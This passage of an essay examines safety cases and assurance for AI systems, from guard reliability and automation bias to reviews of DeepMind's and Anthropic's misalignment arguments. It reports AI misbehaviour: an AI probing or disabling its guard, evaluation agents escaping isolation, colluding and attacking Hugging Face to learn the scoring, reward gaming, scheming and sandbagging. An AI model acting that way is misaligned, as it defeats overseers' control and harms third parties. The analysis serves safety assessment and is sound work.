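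Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The main reason is the lack of a complete specification. If engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably write the program without AI. Retraining a model to remove one error also changes its behaviour on other inputs and may introduce new errors. These problems weaken both legs of a British nuclear justification. Good production practice prevents fewer faults when nobody can trace the designers' intentions through to the model's behaviour, and independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from outside.

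Adelard nevertheless sees three ways to justify using AI:

- The AI's failures cannot cause a hazard.
- Other components, or people, prevent the hazard.
- The AI removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British standard.

The last of these goes beyond the case for guards. Using a robot that fails fairly often might still be justified if it keeps workers out of a dangerous area.

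Adelard is more doubtful about fully autonomous AI. Nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take, so a monitor could only respond once something had become unsafe. Adelard would probably confine full autonomy to uses that don't affect safety, or to settings where physical barriers limit the damage, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

### Why two versions fail together

When a guard itself uses AI, the case for it depends on diversity. If the AI and the guard each fail once in 1,000 demands, they will both fail on the same demand once in a million only if their failures are independent.

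Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why independence is unlikely, and Littlewood extended their model with Douglas Miller in 1989. Suppose separate teams write programs for the same task. The difficulty of a demand is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those the teams might write fails on it. If a demand has difficulty θ, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all demands, the probability of a joint failure is

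(mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Suppose a program has a 0.01 probability of failing on each of a tenth of demands and never fails on the rest. A single program fails once in 1,000 demands. Two programs fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01², or once in 100,000 demands. That is 100 times less often than one program fails, but ten times more often than if their failures were independent.

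Littlewood and Miller found a more hopeful case, in which teams use different methods and the demands that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula for the probability that both fail. If the covariance is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But confirming this for very rare failures would take the huge amount of testing that diversity was supposed to avoid.

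Some evidence suggests that AI models share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. This is a reason to doubt a safety case that simply multiplies the failure rates of a guard and the AI it checks, although the study did not measure how often those two would fail together.

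### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012) describes a case in which multiplication is legitimate. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. Assessors give a probability that this second channel is imperfect, which is different from a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

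Suppose the imaginary campus shuttle's AI driver fails to avoid somebody once in 1,000 encounters, and there is a 1% chance that the laser guard has any fault. A perfect guard stops the shuttle every time, so a collision requires both an AI failure and an imperfect guard. The probability of a collision is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

Two programs tend to fail together because some demands are hard for both. But a hard demand cannot change whether the guard contains a fault, because that was settled when the engineers built it. So once the probability that the AI fails on a demand and the probability that the guard contains a fault are known, multiplying them gives a cautious estimate of how likely both are to fail on the same demand. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that a faulty guard fails every time the AI does.

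In practice assessors do not know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about one may be linked to their doubts about the other. For example, the engineers might have given the AI and the guard the same wrong assumption about how fast people step into the road. If assessors think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake that defeats both, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. False alarms need a separate calculation, because a faulty guard may brake dangerously when the AI has made no error.

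The method suits simple guards but is of little use for a guard that relies on a neural network, because nobody could credibly claim a 99% chance that such a guard is perfect. It also assumes that the AI's failures do not depend on whether the guard is faulty. An AI that probed the guard and misbehaved only after finding a fault would break that assumption, and the probability of a collision could then rise as high as 1 in 100. An AI that could switch the guard off could remove the protection altogether.

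### People as checkers

Many developers plan to have a person check the AI's output. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. CSR's researchers found signs of it in breast cancer screening.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. Twenty professional readers examined 60 cases with the software, and another 19 examined the same cases without it. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software was wrong on half of the cancers. On cancers the software left unmarked, readers who used it made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the two groups consisted of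 different people and software in normal use would miss far fewer cancers.

The team later reanalysed a larger study in which 50 readers had each examined 180 cases with and without the software, and which had found no significant average effect. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that the software helped some readers and hindered others. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, it raised the detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most discriminating readers, it lowered the rate for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory and the second group was very small, but it suggests that skilled checkers may lose most on the cases where their skill matters.

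A safety case therefore cannot treat a human reviewer as an independent second channel. It needs evidence of how well reviewers perform when the AI is wrong. Adelard adds that organisations sometimes include a person mainly as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they had little chance of spotting.

### The dispute over alignment and AGI

In a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) went further and called the alignment of opaque models, meaning training them to pursue the goals people intend, "an intractable problem". They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all kinds of tasks, was remote. They described the focus on existential risk as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the industry. They argued that policymakers should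 concentrate on harm from systems only slightly more capable than those of 2025.

The argument for guards is compatible with work on alignment. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, making the AI ten times more reliable lowers the bound on system failure as much as making the guard ten times less likely to be imperfect. Even if a safety case does not count the AI's improved reliability, people near the system still benefit from it.

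Guards also need a definition of unacceptable behaviour, and general-purpose models often lack one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a guard that cannot distinguish a user who wants help with their English from one who wants help with plagiarism. They accept that checking such a model will probably involve more AI. Their longer report calls guarding AGI infeasible and turns to aligning its goals with ours. If alignment is also intractable, their approach leaves little defence against AGI except resistance and recovery, so it relies heavily on AGI being far away.

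Bloomfield and Rushby had argued that language models lack the models of the world that real intelligence needs, and that the technology was a long way from real intelligence. Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 count heavily against the second claim, although mathematics does not test every human ability. In October, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm without human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous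 problem* (2026).

The Riemann proof is also excellent evidence for outside checks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which conventional software checks every step, so nobody had to trust Claude. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended this arrangement for AI-generated designs that conventional tools can check. It worked so well because the hypothesis can be stated exactly, unlike a request to run a business or give medical advice.

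In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

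The incident supports the view that training alone is not enough protection. But the isolation was an outside safeguard, and the agents worked around it. Bloomfield and Rushby had also written that AGI would be no great threat by itself until machines could form teams with shared goals, an ability they considered unique to humans. The agents' cooperation makes that reassurance much weaker, though it does not prove that they had this ability in full.

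Alignment research has made some measurable progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence that at least parts of the alignment problem are tractable, but it does not show that a large model is safe. The researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a lower failure rate in tests is far from the assurance that a critical system needs.

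In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast and Bloomfield and Rushby's view that the threat is remote are both judgements, but METR's account of the agents' motive fits his concern. Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote that existential threats need "massive assurance" even at low probability, and complained that regulators relied on trivial tests. Both points are reasons to improve work on existential risk rather than treat it as a distraction.

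## Assurance 2.0 applied to frontier AI safety cases

Safety cases entered policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how two research teams, with Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl as first authors, proposed borrowing the method from industries such as nuclear power. The UK's AI Safety Institute started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Developers have since begun to publish such arguments. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, the first of which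 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

### A promise to shut down within seven days

The UK institute's researchers also wrote a template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. An inability argument is a safety case which claims that an AI model lacks the abilities needed to cause a given harm. In February 2025, six members of a taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact applied Assurance 2.0 to the template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

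The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch covers familiar kinds of attack, where developers can test how much the model would help an attacker. The other covers kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so nobody can write a test for them. The template relies on monitoring after release instead. The Arcadia team filled in part of this branch with a hypothetical claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim has three parts:

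- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates its safety case within five days.
- The developer takes the model offline within one more day.

Each part needs two probabilities. One is confidence in the subclaim given its evidence, such as a successful shutdown drill, and the other is confidence in a side-claim, for example that the drill resembles a real emergency. The seventh component is a side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

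The team first tried invented values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts method gives a total doubt of 150%, which leaves no confidence.

For 95% confidence overall, the seven doubts can total at most 5%. If they are equal, each is about 0.7%, so each component needs roughly 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer, because 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. A case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

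Such confidence is hard to justify here, because new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks and managers under pressure might not switch off a valuable product. The remaining risk that monitoring will miss an unfamiliar attack is also hard to accept, because nobody can say how much harm such an attack would do. The Arcadia team suggested putting more weight on resilience.

All seven components concern how quickly people and organisations respond. Better tests of the model's abilities would therefore not strengthen this part of the case.

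#### Language models as a panel of experts

The team also looked for a repeatable way to quantify doubts. It adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and estimate again. Its experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. They answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed little.

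The team tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The team then used the panel to assess eight doubts about the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, and a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar results.

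Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy when all 50 experts are the same model and share its blind spots. The Metaculus questions also had known answers, whereas nobody can yet check most of the estimates about the template. In any case, the 99.3% figure does not depend on the panel.

The team also proposed a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the chance that a doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. In the example, the doubt about detecting attacks scored 1.38 and the doubt about the shutdown scored 0.85. With the two terms weighted equally, the gain in confidence hardly affected the order, because it was only 0.08 for one doubt and 0.03 for the other.

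#### Why diverse arguments might do better

The 99.3% requirement arises because the claim depends on every component. If two independent arguments could each establish the claim alone, 78% confidence in each would be enough, since multiplying the two doubts of 22% leaves just under 5%. If each argument had seven components, each component would need about 96.5% confidence rather than 99.3%.

The Arcadia team suggested looking for arguments that rely on different mechanisms. Independence may be hard to find because, as the team also pointed out, monitoring, revision and shutdown might share staff and budget. Bloomfield and Rushby's later formulas would not remove this difficulty, because a shutdown within seven days needs all three.

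### The review of DeepMind's case

The Arcadia team recommended that outsiders challenge developers' safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a second team's attempt to do this, using Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team came from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI, another non-profit. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

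Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, first released in 2025, describe DeepMind's tests for two abilities they consider necessary for it. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself, one's surroundings and one's deployment, and to use that knowledge. They say that a model which fails the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. The argument has two branches:

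1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both branches hold, one missing ability is enough to rule out severe harm. DeepMind supports the first branch with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

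Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for making its reasoning explicit and releasing the tests, but they struggled to establish what it was claiming. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but most of the text concerns only harm from scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever its cause.

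DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The paper also did not precisely define "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people.

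The paper also lacked a system model, a description of everything the safety case covers. The reviewers built one with 11 components, including the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, the monitors and the people who approve its work. In their view, DeepMind tested only the language model. Stored notes or a detailed prompt could give a deployed model information about its situation that it would not have worked out by itself. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, so that the safety case would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of them.

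#### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind argued that because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. According to the diagram, "threat modelling and examples" would support this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. DeepMind had itself listed several reasons for doubt, including that AI works faster than people and may receive weaker oversight.

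The reviewers offered two main counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone having to hide anything.

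The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The review puts CrowdStrike's cost to the UK at $2 billion or more, but its source gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate. The examples count against DeepMind's broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because companies release huge numbers of software changes and very few turn out this badly. A schemer would have to find one of those few on purpose and get it approved.

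The appendix briefly mentions a closer example, the Société Générale case, in which a trader under ordinary oversight deliberately hid unauthorised positions that cost the French bank billions of euros. It is hard to say whether this took top human-level stealth without a definition of the term.

#### The evidence and the counter-cases

The reviewers then rated DeepMind's results using the idea behind confirmation measures. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broad claims that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model realizing that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. A model could also fail because it was bad at using tools or was deliberately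 underperforming (sandbagging).

The two people who did this exercise found it valuable as a discipline but said its outputs "were not directly useful". They gave ratings in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. This is disappointing, because this part of Assurance 2.0 is supposed to make judgements about evidence more rigorous.

The team also wrote three counter-cases:

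- **The tests cannot support the conclusion.** They cover too little, DeepMind has not ruled out sandbagging, and testing from outside cannot give the assurance that such a critical system needs.
- **DeepMind relies too much on human oversight.** It does not say who reviews the model's work or who can stop it. AI can produce more than people can check, and many copies of a model may make the same mistake.
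- **Testing the product is not enough.** DeepMind also needs to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering and has managers who can resist commercial pressure.

These three are more limited than the counter-cases Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, because they are meant to show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that the system is unsafe. The first also uses the one-in-a-billion standard, which hardly any set of tests on a language model could meet.

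#### How far the criticism reaches

How much some of the criticisms matter depends on whether DeepMind meant the case to support deployment decisions or as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests a role in deployment. But DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, and Phuong and colleagues present their paper as showing how the tests could form part of a safety case. The reviewers could not tell which it was and applied the standards for a deployment decision. If the paper was research, the missing hazard analysis and system model are gaps to fill before anyone relies on it, but the doubts about the stealth premise matter either way.

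The review is also a limited test of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield helped to invent the method and shared responsibility for the review's methodology, while four other people carried out the investigation. No comparison team reviewed the same case without the method. Many of the problems were already apparent in the first unstructured reading, especially to the more experienced members. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have helped even then, but experienced safety engineers might have found most of the problems without it.

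One doubt from that first reading received little further attention. DeepMind called its case an inability argument, but the case relies on human oversight to set the level of stealth a model would need. That makes it partly a control argument, which claims that safeguards would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. DeepMind therefore also needs evidence that the oversight works, which tests of a model's abilities cannot provide.

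### Safety from the start of development

The third counter-case resembles a broader criticism from the University of York. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In their account, an AI safety case is mostly an argument, made once a model is finished, that testers have found nothing dangerous enough to prevent its release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

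Under the proposal, developers would start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They would keep a hazard log that records each hazard and who must deal with it. They would first try to remove the hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

The worked example begins with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe. The two hazards are a model that only appears to share its developer's aims and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Weapons knowledge, for instance, enters through the training data, and developers cannot filter it out completely. Further training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests,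 and other safeguards can catch some of those it doesn't refuse.

Feakins and colleagues also answer Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind *AI Control*, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case requires developers to do this throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written only to confirm a decision.

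The proposal by Feakins and colleagues would have filled several of the gaps in DeepMind's case, especially the missing hazard analysis. It would help less with the central problem, which is that AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A complete record of decisions would show that the developer had taken care, but the developer would still need tests to find out whether the decisions had worked. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods may not transfer to frontier AI, and that the field has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

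### Reviews with inside access

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments using non-public material. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

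Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

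Barrett and colleagues judged whether DeepMind had justified its claim, but did not estimate how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Jurkovic and colleagues judged both the argument and the risk, and reached different verdicts on the two. A model may well be safe enough even if its developer's safety case is poor.

METR's agreement also relies on much the same argument as DeepMind's case, that the models are not yet capable enough. That argument weakens as models improve. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors released within four months, and the reviewers pointed out that developers are working to improve planning and awareness because these abilities make products more useful. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already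 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Assessors who are given access to a developer's private data may not be able to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had to leave out. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend for confidential evidence, but other researchers cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.
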